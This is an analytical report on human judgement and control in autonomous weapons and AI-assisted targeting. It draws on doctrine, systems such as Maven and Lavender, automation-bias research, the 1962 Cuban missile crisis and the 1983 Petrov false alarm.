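# Human psychology and human control in autonomous weapons targeting

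## What does a human decide when a weapon selects its own target?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them since the early 1990s. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. The United States has used one, the Maven Smart System, in its 2026 war against Iran, and Israel has used others in Gaza.

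People can take part in an attack at many points and do different work at each, so asking whether a human is in control, as people often do in public debate about autonomous weapons, is too coarse. An officer may choose the target, check a target that software has chosen, or decide only that the situation calls for force and leave the rest to the weapon. Whether any of this makes attacks more accurate or more lawful is largely an empirical question, and the evidence from past crises, experiments and recent wars is mixed.

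### One attack, from detection to assessment

Soldiers call the sequence of steps leading to a strike the targeting cycle or, less formally, the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for short-notice targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" a target is to establish what it is and its exact location. The "target" step covers the legal checks, the choice of weapon and the approval. Targets planned days ahead involve the same work, with more time to do it.

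*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses a fictional attack to show where software enters this sequence. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths from air strikes and is critical of military AI, wrote the story. It is simplified, but Airwars says the technology in it is in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

The story begins with an army watching a town across the border, from which enemy forces have launched attacks. Its algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. By this point, people have already decided what the sensors should look for. The Air Force wants commanders to set those priorities in advance and to have some idea of what a sensor may collect before they task it.

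Identification comes next. The army tracks every phone that enters the area around the building. Software intercepts a text message from one of them and translates it, and the translation includes the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so nobody checks the translation. The system matches the phone to a thirty-year-old man named Christo. A scoring model has rated his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which is the cut-off for membership. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, on evidence that includes social media posts, six calls in two weeks to enemy soldiers and three trips past an enemy base. The analyst reads only some of it and confirms. Air Force doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the thing is friend, foe or neutral, what type of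 platform it is, and, where possible, what it intends. Christo is classed as a foe based on the score, and his intent is inferred from a machine translation of one text message.

Command approves the report and sends a surveillance drone. (The Air Force's "track" step means keeping sensors on the target; if they lose it, identification may have to start again.) The drone's software detects three trucks and four people loading crates, and classifies the people as military-aged males from their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected to the recent attacks and recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

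Under the Air Force's procedure, staff would now check the proposed strike against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when, against whom and how it may use weapons. They would also estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects. They would then match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. This step can be the longest of the six. An air commander may delegate approval to the chief of the operations floor, but for certain sensitive targets the authority may belong to someone above the commander of the whole joint force.

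Two steps remain. Before the attack, someone confirms again that the target is hostile, and the weapon's operator must receive and understand the order. Afterwards, sensors record the result, and staff judge whether the strike worked and whether to recommend another.

People act at every stage, but nobody in the story chose Christo. The analyst decided only whether the evidence on the screen was good enough to let the score stand. Whoever set the cut-off at seven, long before Christo's phone entered the area, may have had the most influence over what happened to him, because a cut-off of eight would have left him recorded as a civilian.

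People also set the three-minute limit. The Air Force accepts that some targets require a decision within minutes, but warns that compressing the process raises the risk to non-combatants and friendly troops. It asks commanders to weigh this danger against the risk of losing the target. It also warns that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", working through targets and losing sight of why they are attacking them.

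### Weapons that select and software that recommends

The Pentagon currently defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator" but otherwise kept the 2012 wording. There is no internationally agreed definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American definition depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. It therefore includes a radar-hunting drone from the 1990s but excludes a far more sophisticated AI model that only produces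 a list of names.

List-producing software is older still. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes SAGE, an American air-defence network that from the late 1950s combined radar reports into tracks and highlighted which defences could reach an intruder. Operators then ordered the engagement. Its successors handle much more varied data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Israel's Lavender as a database that scores people on patterns such as phone contacts, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them by the threat they supposedly pose. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Each target that such a system proposes is called a nomination. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a lethal action.

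Unlike an autonomous weapon, a system that nominates targets harms nobody until a person approves a nomination. A reviewer who can only accept or reject nominations can remove targets from the machine's list but not add any. If the reviewer accepts everything, the force attacks the same targets that an autonomous weapon running the same software would have attacked, only somewhat later. The difference between the two systems therefore depends on how often reviewers reject nominations and whether they reject the right ones.

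Reviewers are less likely to refuse a target when they have many to review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven with twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such a system is attractive because it needs fewer staff, but that also means fewer people look at each target. The way a target is presented also makes refusal less likely, because a reviewer who first encounters a man as a high score starts from the machine's assessment of him. Wood and colleagues go further and argue that nomination software lets people offload the "morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets". They think autonomous weapons may raise this worry less, and that for narrow ones the main concerns are reliability and predictability. That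 is plausible for a drone built to attack radars, whose user has decided in advance what kind of thing it will hit, but much less plausible for a weapon that searches for people.

A person who must approve an attack can still refuse, ask for more time and answer for the result. Advocates of "meaningful human control" want that person to have a real chance to do so, which they think requires enough understanding, time and authority to direct the attack.

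### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers use the image of a loop to describe a person's role in an attack. A person is *in the loop* when they must approve each attack, *on the loop* when they watch and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when no one can intervene once the weapon is activated.

Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself on impact, kept a person in the loop. According to the Just Security essay *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators largely piloted the drone and gave up control only for the final dive, when its guidance could pursue the selected target even without a data link. The Congressional Research Service also counts "fire and forget" missiles as having a person in the loop, because a person picks the target even though the missile steers itself there.

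The essay's example of a weapon with a person on the loop is the Altius drone, which the American company Anduril has marketed in those terms. The drone can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. This kind of supervision suits defence against many incoming missiles at once, when a crew may not have time to approve each shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive replaced by the 2023 text, allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against such attacks, but did not allow them to select humans as targets.

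The Harpy is the standard example of a weapon with people out of the loop. A more recent example is the V2U, a Russian drone. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it uses AI to find, choose and attack targets where jamming has cut the radio link.

An autonomous weapon may have a person on the loop or out of it. The person's role often depends on policy as much as engineering. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius drone identifies a possible target, the operator must make the final call. This puts the operator in the loop, even though the drone could function without one. Outsiders can also struggle to tell from the evidence what role a person played. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya had attacked retreating forces autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

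The human's role can also change during flight. Ukrainian firms sell modules for "last-mile autonomy", which take over the attack when jamming cuts the drone's link to its pilot. Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous armed drone that lost communications was to select only targets that an authorised person had already selected. That rule can be unclear in practice, because the Pentagon lets a person select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. The Just Security essay gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers each attack.

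### Too much trust and too little

A person in the loop helps only if they judge the machine's output well. Psychologists describe two ways people fail to do this. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is sound, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than a person.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives civilian examples. The British Post Office made errors of commission when it wrongfully prosecuted 736 of its branch managers because officials believed a faulty accounting system over the evidence against it. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot,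 in 2016, the driver relied on the system to monitor the road while he watched a film, and it failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In Christo's story, confirming a mistaken score would be an error of commission. It would be an error of omission if there were a clinic beside the community centre and the analyst never looked for one because the software had flagged nothing.

Neither bias can be identified from a single decision. An analyst who approves a nomination in ten seconds may be acting sensibly if the system is nearly always right, but recklessly if it is right six times in ten. Calling the habit a bias requires knowing the system's accuracy, which is hard to learn in war. Greater accuracy does not remove the problem. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues has found more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

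Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, concludes that the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, and that sometimes the person should stay out of the loop. Her example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they do and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example shows that adding a person to a process can make it worse, but its application to targeting is limited. A launch has one right outcome, which engineers can test thousands of times, while the status of a man beside a truck may stay in dispute even after he is killed.

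### Choosing, checking and deciding to use force

The loop describes when a person can act and leaves open what the person is deciding. Three roles are worth keeping apart.

A person who *chooses targets* looks at the world with a military purpose and picks out what to attack, as the Switchblade operator does. A person who *checks a machine's choice* asks whether the nominated target is correct, as Christo's analyst did. A person who *decides whether to use force at all* faces a question that correct identification does not settle. Even if Christo is an enemy soldier, a commander might refuse the strike because it would kill the neighbours or achieve nothing. The Air Force similarly tells its planners that no potential target matters "merely because it exists".

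One officer may fill all three roles within a minute, but technology can separate them. When software nominates targets, people mostly check them, and someone with authority decides on force. With a Harpy, people decide on force before launch, when they also set the kind of target and the limits on the weapon, but no one chooses or checks the particular radar it hits. American policy permits this. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The policy therefore requires a person to decide on the use of force, but not to choose or check the particular target.

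For each role, one can ask whether a person's intervention improves the outcome compared with leaving the same system alone. This depends on whether it spares people the force should not have attacked, and on how much delay and how many missed lawful targets it causes. One can also ask how the intervention changes what the force strikes, meaning which targets it adds or removes and how much it delays attacks. The answers can differ. For example, a reviewer who rejected a fifth of nominations at random would change the list considerably but, on average, leave the same share of mistakes in it.

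## What did stress and judgement do to weapons decisions in October 1962?

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island, which his government called a quarantine. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

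In October 1962 people chose the targets, checked them and decided whether to attack, with no software to suggest targets. The crisis is therefore a case of human judgement working alone, under about as much strain as officers and politicians ever face. On 27 October, the most dangerous day, the captain of a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo, and two Soviet generals shot down a U-2 against orders. Kennedy chose not to retaliate, although his advisers had favoured an air strike at the start of the crisis.

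### Signals to a submarine

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Bay, near Murmansk, on 1 October with orders to sail secretly to the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that nobody on the American side knew about the warheads at the time.

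On 24 October Kennedy told his advisers that he did not want the first thing American forces attacked to be a Russian submarine. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, replied, "put pressure on the submarine, move it out of that area by pressure", according to a chronology by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. Ships would drop practice depth charges, about the size of hand grenades, as a signal to surface. The State Department sent Moscow a notice explaining the procedure. According to the chronology, which relies on a book by an American naval veteran, the notice reached the submarines on 25 October, but the Soviet commanders later told interviewers that they never received it (National Security Archive, 2012).

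Three days after that meeting, American destroyers found the submarine B-59 in the Sargasso Sea. Officers of the USS Beale noted in the ship's log (National Security Archive, *Deck Log Book*, 1962) that at 16:59 they dropped five hand grenades as a challenge and got no response. Advisers in Washington had chosen practice charges as a harmless signal, but John Peterson, a lieutenant on the Beale, later said that he and his crew resented being limited to them. They pushed grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins in place until the tubes fell apart in the water, so that the grenades went off beside the hull. This made the signal more dangerous than Washington had intended.

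B-59 was not designed for warm seas, and conditions inside were dreadful. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard and recalled temperatures of about 50 °C in the compartments and 60 to 65 °C in the diesel compartment and sonar cabin. Carbon dioxide was several times above its normal level, drinking water was short, and sailors fainted, rested and went back to work. Anatoly Andreyev, a submariner on the same mission, wrote in his diary of skin rashes and of men losing 30 to 40 per cent of their weight. The submarines had no reliable link to Moscow, and their crews followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio.

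### Who saw what on B-59

Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, gave the best-known account to a Russian journalist. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he compares the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. After about four hours, with the batteries nearly flat, a louder blast made the crew think the end had come. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, lost his temper. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have begun above them. Orlov remembers him saying, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

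Arkhipov places the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced among the American ships. His only known public account is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, published in English as *Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He describes aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower. About a second before one of them opened fire with its cannon, it switched on searchlights so powerful that they hurt the eyes of the men on the bridge. The commander "physically could not give any orders" and could not understand what was happening. When he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov does not mention a nuclear torpedo or any action of his own.

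Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version in 2012 to Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive. In his account, as the Archive (2022) relates it, Savitsky panicked on the bridge and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get down the narrow stairway because the signalling officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

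These versions may describe two separate moments. In *Nuclear Folly*, a history of the crisis, Serhii Plokhy drew on the memories of two more officers aboard, the navigator Viktor Mikhailov and the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko. According to Peace News's summary of their evidence, Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was underwater, changed his mind, then gave the order again on the surface. Unlike Ketov, Leonenko says Savitsky reached the control room and gave the order there. He says the signalling officer got stuck *behind* the captain, which kept Arkhipov on the bridge long enough to see an American ship flashing an apology.

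Gary Slaughter, the young officer who sent that apology from the destroyer USS Cony, supports part of this account. In Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis*, he recalls an aircraft dropping blinding flash devices for its cameras, the submarine turning to point its bow tubes at his ship, and Savitsky acknowledging his message. Slaughter learned about the nuclear torpedo only decades later, which may have affected how he remembers the turn.

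The evidence is strongest for the order Savitsky gave underwater, since Orlov, Mikhailov and Leonenko were all aboard and all report it. The evidence for what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the bridge is weaker. Orlov, Ketov, Leonenko and Mikhailov did not see the exchange, and by 1997 Savitsky was dead and Arkhipov was the only living witness. Arkhipov also had a reason to be reticent, since he opened his talk by attacking a newspaper article about the incident as a slander on the Soviet navy. His silence about the nuclear torpedo therefore counts for little against the other accounts. In 2002 the commanders of the other submarines did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order, but ten years later one of them, Ketov, was telling the story as fact.

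### The three-man vote

In the popular version, Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war by voting against firing a nuclear torpedo. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) repeats the story but calls its details controversial. In the story, each captain could fire the nuclear torpedo only if all three senior officers aboard agreed; Savitsky gave the order, one officer supported him, and Arkhipov refused. The nuclear-policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) presents the story as fact and adds that the three men had promised one another beforehand to fire only if they were unanimous.

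None of the accounts above includes a vote. In Orlov's account, a furious captain calms down, talks to two colleagues and makes the decision himself. In Ketov's, one man calls another back from a stairway. A later Arms Control Wonk post, *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that Plokhy's history "does not confirm the vote".

There is better evidence for a rule requiring consent. Savranskaya told the press in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm any order to launch, a remark the National Security Archive has republished. Such a rule would have made Arkhipov's agreement necessary, but it wouldn't show that anyone asked for it. Accounts of the rule also conflict. According to Burr and Blanton, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-130 warned his captain that arming it required permission from headquarters.

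The accounts from B-59 better support the idea that Arkhipov could see something Savitsky had missed and had the standing to make the captain listen than the idea that a formal vote let him veto a launch. He was of equal rank and belonged to the brigade's staff, not the submarine's crew. The distinction matters for weapons today because adding a second approver looks like a good safeguard if a formal veto prevented a launch.

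### When does gunfire count as an attack?

For Arkhipov, the "crucial question" was why B-59 did not use its weapons. He quoted the commander's written instructions, which allowed the use of conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or "in case of an armed attack at the submarine". The decision therefore depended on whether cannon fire from an aircraft counted as an armed attack.

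Savitsky faced an unusual identification problem because he knew that the aircraft was American and roughly what type it was, but not what its crew intended. When a Soviet warning system wrongly reported American missiles in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to ask whether the missiles existed; Savitsky had no doubt that the bangs and flashes were real. Better sensors would have helped him only a little, because shells aimed to pass close to a submarine look much like shells that were meant to hit it and missed. Time settled the question of intent. The aircraft made twelve passes in all, and Arkhipov recalled that the later ones were less worrying. By then the submarine's crew had seen the plane fire without hitting them.

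The crew would have lost that evidence if the commander had reacted too quickly. Arkhipov imagined him instinctively ordering an emergency dive after the first burst. Once underwater, nobody would have wondered whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it. "That is war," he said. The dive would have been a sensible way to protect the crew, but it would have left them wrongly certain that the plane had shot at them.

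It is still unclear how much shooting there was. Arkhipov counted more than 300 shells, and Leonenko remembered gunfire so loud that nobody in the control room could talk. Slaughter wrote only of flash devices. The Beale's officers logged that the submarine surfaced at 20:50 and that aircraft began "illumination and photographic runs" two minutes later. They noted no gunfire, although a terse deck log may leave things out. If some of what seemed to be gunfire was really photography, Savitsky mistook both what he saw and its purpose.

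Arkhipov's quotation covers only conventional weapons. The instructions for the nuclear torpedo seem to have been oral and stricter. The Archive's 2012 report says that captains could use it if an American attack holed the hull, above or below the waterline. *Cuban Missile Crisis Comes to the Front*, on a website for veterans of an American destroyer, says that the fleet's chief of staff dictated three conditions for the captains to enter in their logs: depth bombs had ruptured the pressure hull, gunfire had hit the submarine on the surface, or Moscow had given the order. Shells passing alongside the submarine would not have met any of these conditions.

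Under a rule of that kind, the captain checks for a hole instead of guessing at a pilot's motives. The rule is easier to apply under stress, but it lets the enemy strike first. If Ketov and Leonenko are right, though, Savitsky called for the torpedo anyway, before anything had hit the submarine. Orlov thought the bigger danger was an accident, with exhausted men handling weapons on a submarine whose equipment kept failing.

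### Two generals and a U-2

Earlier that day, Soviet officers in Cuba had a much clearer view of their target. Low-flying American jets had been crossing the island for several days. General Leonid Garbuz, a deputy commander of the Soviet forces there, recalled dozens overhead every hour and called it a "psychic attack". Most Soviet commanders expected an invasion. *Dragon Lady Down* (Plokhy, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) reconstructs the events from officers' recollections. On the evening of 26 October, the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, told Moscow that his anti-aircraft units would fire if the Americans struck. The units waited up all night, but no strike came. At about eight in the morning, Pliyev issued a more restrictive order to fire only if the enemy attacked directly. The duty officer of the air-defence division, Major Nikolai Serovoi, then began a second consecutive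 24-hour shift.

An hour later radar picked up a single aircraft above 20 kilometres. It was a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson, who spent more than an hour photographing Soviet positions on the island. Regimental commanders pressed Serovoi for permission to shoot it down. He passed the request to General Stepan Grechko, Pliyev's deputy for air defence. Pliyev, who had kidney disease, had gone to rest. Both generals knew that he had forbidden anyone to fire on American planes without his direct order, and according to HistoryNet they tried twice to telephone him.

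Then a radar operator warned that the plane would be back at Guantanamo, the American base in Cuba, in five minutes. "I have made a decision to shoot him down," Grechko told Garbuz, adding that they would probably both have to answer for it. Garbuz agreed. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed Anderson. Alexei Ryapenko, the lieutenant who pressed the firing buttons, said later that he "just happened to be at the end of the chain".

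Both generals correctly identified the plane as a reconnaissance aircraft, not a bomber. Grechko's concern was that it would carry home photographs of the Soviet positions. Moscow gave the same reason the next day, when Ivanov and Malinovsky (1962) reported in *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* that the unit had fired to keep the photographs out of American hands. Since the generals had identified the target correctly, even a perfect recognition system would not have stopped them from making a decision about force that belonged to someone else.

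Confusion over orders contributed to the shootdown. Colonel Grigory Danilevich, who was at the division's command post, later said it had not been clear whether they were authorised to use missiles. Pliyev had repeatedly asked Moscow for permission to shoot down spy planes, so his deputies could tell themselves that he would have approved. The punishment was light. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) wrote, "We believe that you were too hasty," explaining that the two governments had been close to an agreement.

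Here too a second senior officer was present, but he did not change the decision. Garbuz had seen the same radar picture as Grechko, lived through the same week of overflights and expected the same invasion. He had no information that might have changed Grechko's mind, and by offering to share the blame he may have made the decision easier. A second approver seems to help mainly when he knows something the first does not, or wants something different.

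The shooting may nonetheless have helped to end the crisis. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that Khrushchev was alarmed to learn that an officer in Cuba had fired on his own authority, and feared that "a single spark might cause an explosion". Plokhy thinks this fear was a key reason Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms. This outcome was lucky, because the generals had not intended it and it depended on Kennedy, who did not know that they had acted alone.

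### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy's advisers began by assuming they would have to bomb. On the morning of 16 October, before the president's first meeting on the missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, agreed that the country had to remove them "by military effort". One general warned that waiting until the missiles were ready could set off a nuclear war, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*. In *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recorded a speaker, apparently Kennedy, as certain that the United States should at least destroy all the known missiles. The president's brother Robert, then attorney general, wrote in *Thirteen Days* (1969), his memoir of the crisis, that an air strike had seemed the only possible course. He passed the president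 a note saying that he now knew how Tojo, the Japanese leader, felt when planning Pearl Harbor.

Six days later Kennedy announced a blockade instead. Secrecy had given him time to consider the options. He kept to his public schedule while the Pentagon studied a quick air strike and the State Department looked for a way to act without surprising allies, as Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues explain in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The objections to bombing accumulated. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), McNamara told him on 21 October that landings could follow within seven days of the first air attack. Kennedy's generals could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile. Robert Kennedy's note about Tojo suggests that a surprise attack on a small country also troubled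 him.

According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), McNamara supported a blockade on 20 October by citing an intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through. One participant opposed an ultimatum as too risky and said that the Soviets would remove the missiles only if Washington offered something in return. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* show that the Joint Chiefs still recommended an air strike that day, to begin on 23 October.

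The psychologist Irving Janis made the Cuban missile crisis famous as an example of good group decision-making. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he used "groupthink" to describe how members of a close-knit group can value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives. His leading example was the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which Kennedy approved after little real debate. Many of the same people advised him in 1962, but Kennedy changed the procedure. He asked advisers to challenge proposals beyond their own specialities, brought in outside experts, let the group split up to develop rival plans, and stayed away from some sessions so people would speak freely.

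Janis's account is persuasive about the blockade, but it compares only two cases, and procedure was not the only difference between them. By the second, Kennedy had a recent humiliation to learn from. The Soviet side does not fit the account neatly either. Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw the missiles when he took the matter to the Presidium, the party's ruling body, and nobody dissented. The meeting had the outward signs of groupthink, yet it approved the decision that ended the crisis.

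Good procedure also could not supply facts that nobody in the room had. The Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion without knowing that nuclear warheads for the missiles were already in Cuba. The advisers had carefully discussed submarine signals, unaware that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

By 26 October Kennedy had concluded that the blockade would not remove the missiles. The Miller Center's *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* (2023) records him saying that "we're either going to trade them out" or go in and get them. JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that McNamara reported a U-2 overdue the next afternoon, and that confirmation it had been shot down came later in the meeting. Kennedy and McNamara had agreed in advance that if this happened, eight aircraft would destroy the missile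 site responsible within two hours, and the Air Force chief, General Curtis LeMay, had his pilots ready.

Kennedy did not order the reprisal. According to HistoryNet, most of the committee wanted to retaliate and he overruled them, so the group's deliberation cannot explain his choice. He and McNamara both thought the attack was a Soviet escalation and could not reconcile it with the letters that had just arrived from Khrushchev. Khrushchev had not ordered the attack, so a reprisal would have rested on a mistake about who made the decision, and it would probably have killed Soviet soldiers. A person or machine that carried out the agreed plan would have launched it. What a modern AI model would have done would have to be tested in simulation.

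Kennedy was willing to hold back only for a limited time. At nine that evening, according to JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he said he would destroy the anti-aircraft sites if the Soviets fired on American planes the next day and he knew the outcome of the United Nations' talks with them. Khrushchev's acceptance came before any strike on the sites.

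### Why the same pressures pushed both ways

Fear drove the generals in Cuba to shoot and Kennedy and Khrushchev to settle. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people judged risks to be higher and chose safer options, while angry people did the opposite. They tested students, not officers, and nobody measured anyone's emotions in October 1962. Their finding fits the two leaders well, but it fits the generals only if we consider what each person feared. Khrushchev feared a nuclear war, which any shot might start. Grechko and Garbuz feared an air attack within hours, so firing seemed safer to them than letting the photographs reach Washington.

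Anger is harder to defend here. In other wars it has led soldiers to take revenge on civilians, and on B-59, by Orlov's account, it led Savitsky to talk of sinking the ships around him even though his own crew would die. This is close to what Lerner and Keltner would predict, because angry people play down the danger to themselves. Resentment on the Beale had the same effect on a smaller scale.

Concern for honour moved some people towards using weapons and others away from it. Savitsky shouted that his crew would not disgrace the navy. According to Burr and Blanton, Captain Nikolai Shumkov of the B-130 ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer, then told his subordinates that he did not intend to fire it because "we would go up with it". LeMay thought it shameful that Kennedy had "chickened out again". Honour was also part of the case against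 the air strike, because Robert Kennedy did not want his brother to be responsible for another Pearl Harbor.

Fatigue is harder to assess, because tired people can follow a drill well and still think badly. In their review *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (2000), Yvonne Harrison and James Horne concluded that sleep loss most impairs tasks that require people to absorb unexpected information and revise a plan. The missile crew that shot down Anderson carried out its drill without a mistake after a sleepless night. The officers above it had spent that night preparing for an attack that never came, and may have found it hard to stop preparing. But fatigue cannot fully explain the shootdown, because Grechko and Garbuz remembered that Pliyev had forbidden them to fire.

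Time pressure affected all of these. The political scientist McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, distinguishes fast, intuitive judgement, which relies on feelings, from slower, more effortful analysis. She says that fast judgement works well most of the time, but that people under time pressure tend to favour "feelings over facts" in decisions that need analysis. She adds that people find it easier to think of reasons why they are right than why they might be wrong. An officer who expects an invasion may therefore see every plane overhead as further evidence of one.

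Kennedy had six days before he had to announce anything, while Grechko believed he had five minutes and Savitsky had only as long as it took to get down a stairway. Savitsky's extra seconds came partly by accident. In Arkhipov's version, the searchlight shocked Savitsky and left him unable to give an order until he could see where the shells were going, while in Ketov's, a signalling officer was standing in his way.

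## Have people corrected mistaken warning and targeting systems?

The officers of October 1962 interpreted what they saw without help from software. In later incidents, a computer had often labelled a signal as a missile before anyone had to decide how to respond. People have rejected some false labels, accepted others, and at times misread or ignored correct data. The best-documented incidents include examples of all three, and some involve more than one.

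### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, a control centre for the Soviet satellites that watched for American missile launches. US-Soviet relations were already tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Within minutes the system reported a second launch, and soon it had reported five in total. Missiles would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his commander that the system was giving false information.

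The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches. The count kept rising because different clouds reflected the light one after another, according to armscontrol.ru, a Russian arms-control website. The later alarms seemed to confirm the first, but they had the same cause.

Petrov explained his decision differently at different times. In an account held by the National Security Archive, he describes a funny feeling in his gut and explains, "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles." According to Physics Today, he also doubted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. By 2015 he was stressing the radar. In an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he denied having thought about whether he would start a world war and said he had been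 too busy working out how far he could trust the computer.

The empty radar screens were weaker evidence of a false alarm than they might seem. Ground radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so in the first minutes it would have shown nothing whether or not the Americans had attacked. The number of missiles was stronger evidence, but only if Petrov was right about how the Americans would fight. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* points out that another officer might have taken five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Petrov put his confidence at "only 50/50", which, taken literally, means that an officer who dismissed every alarm like this one would be wrong half the time.

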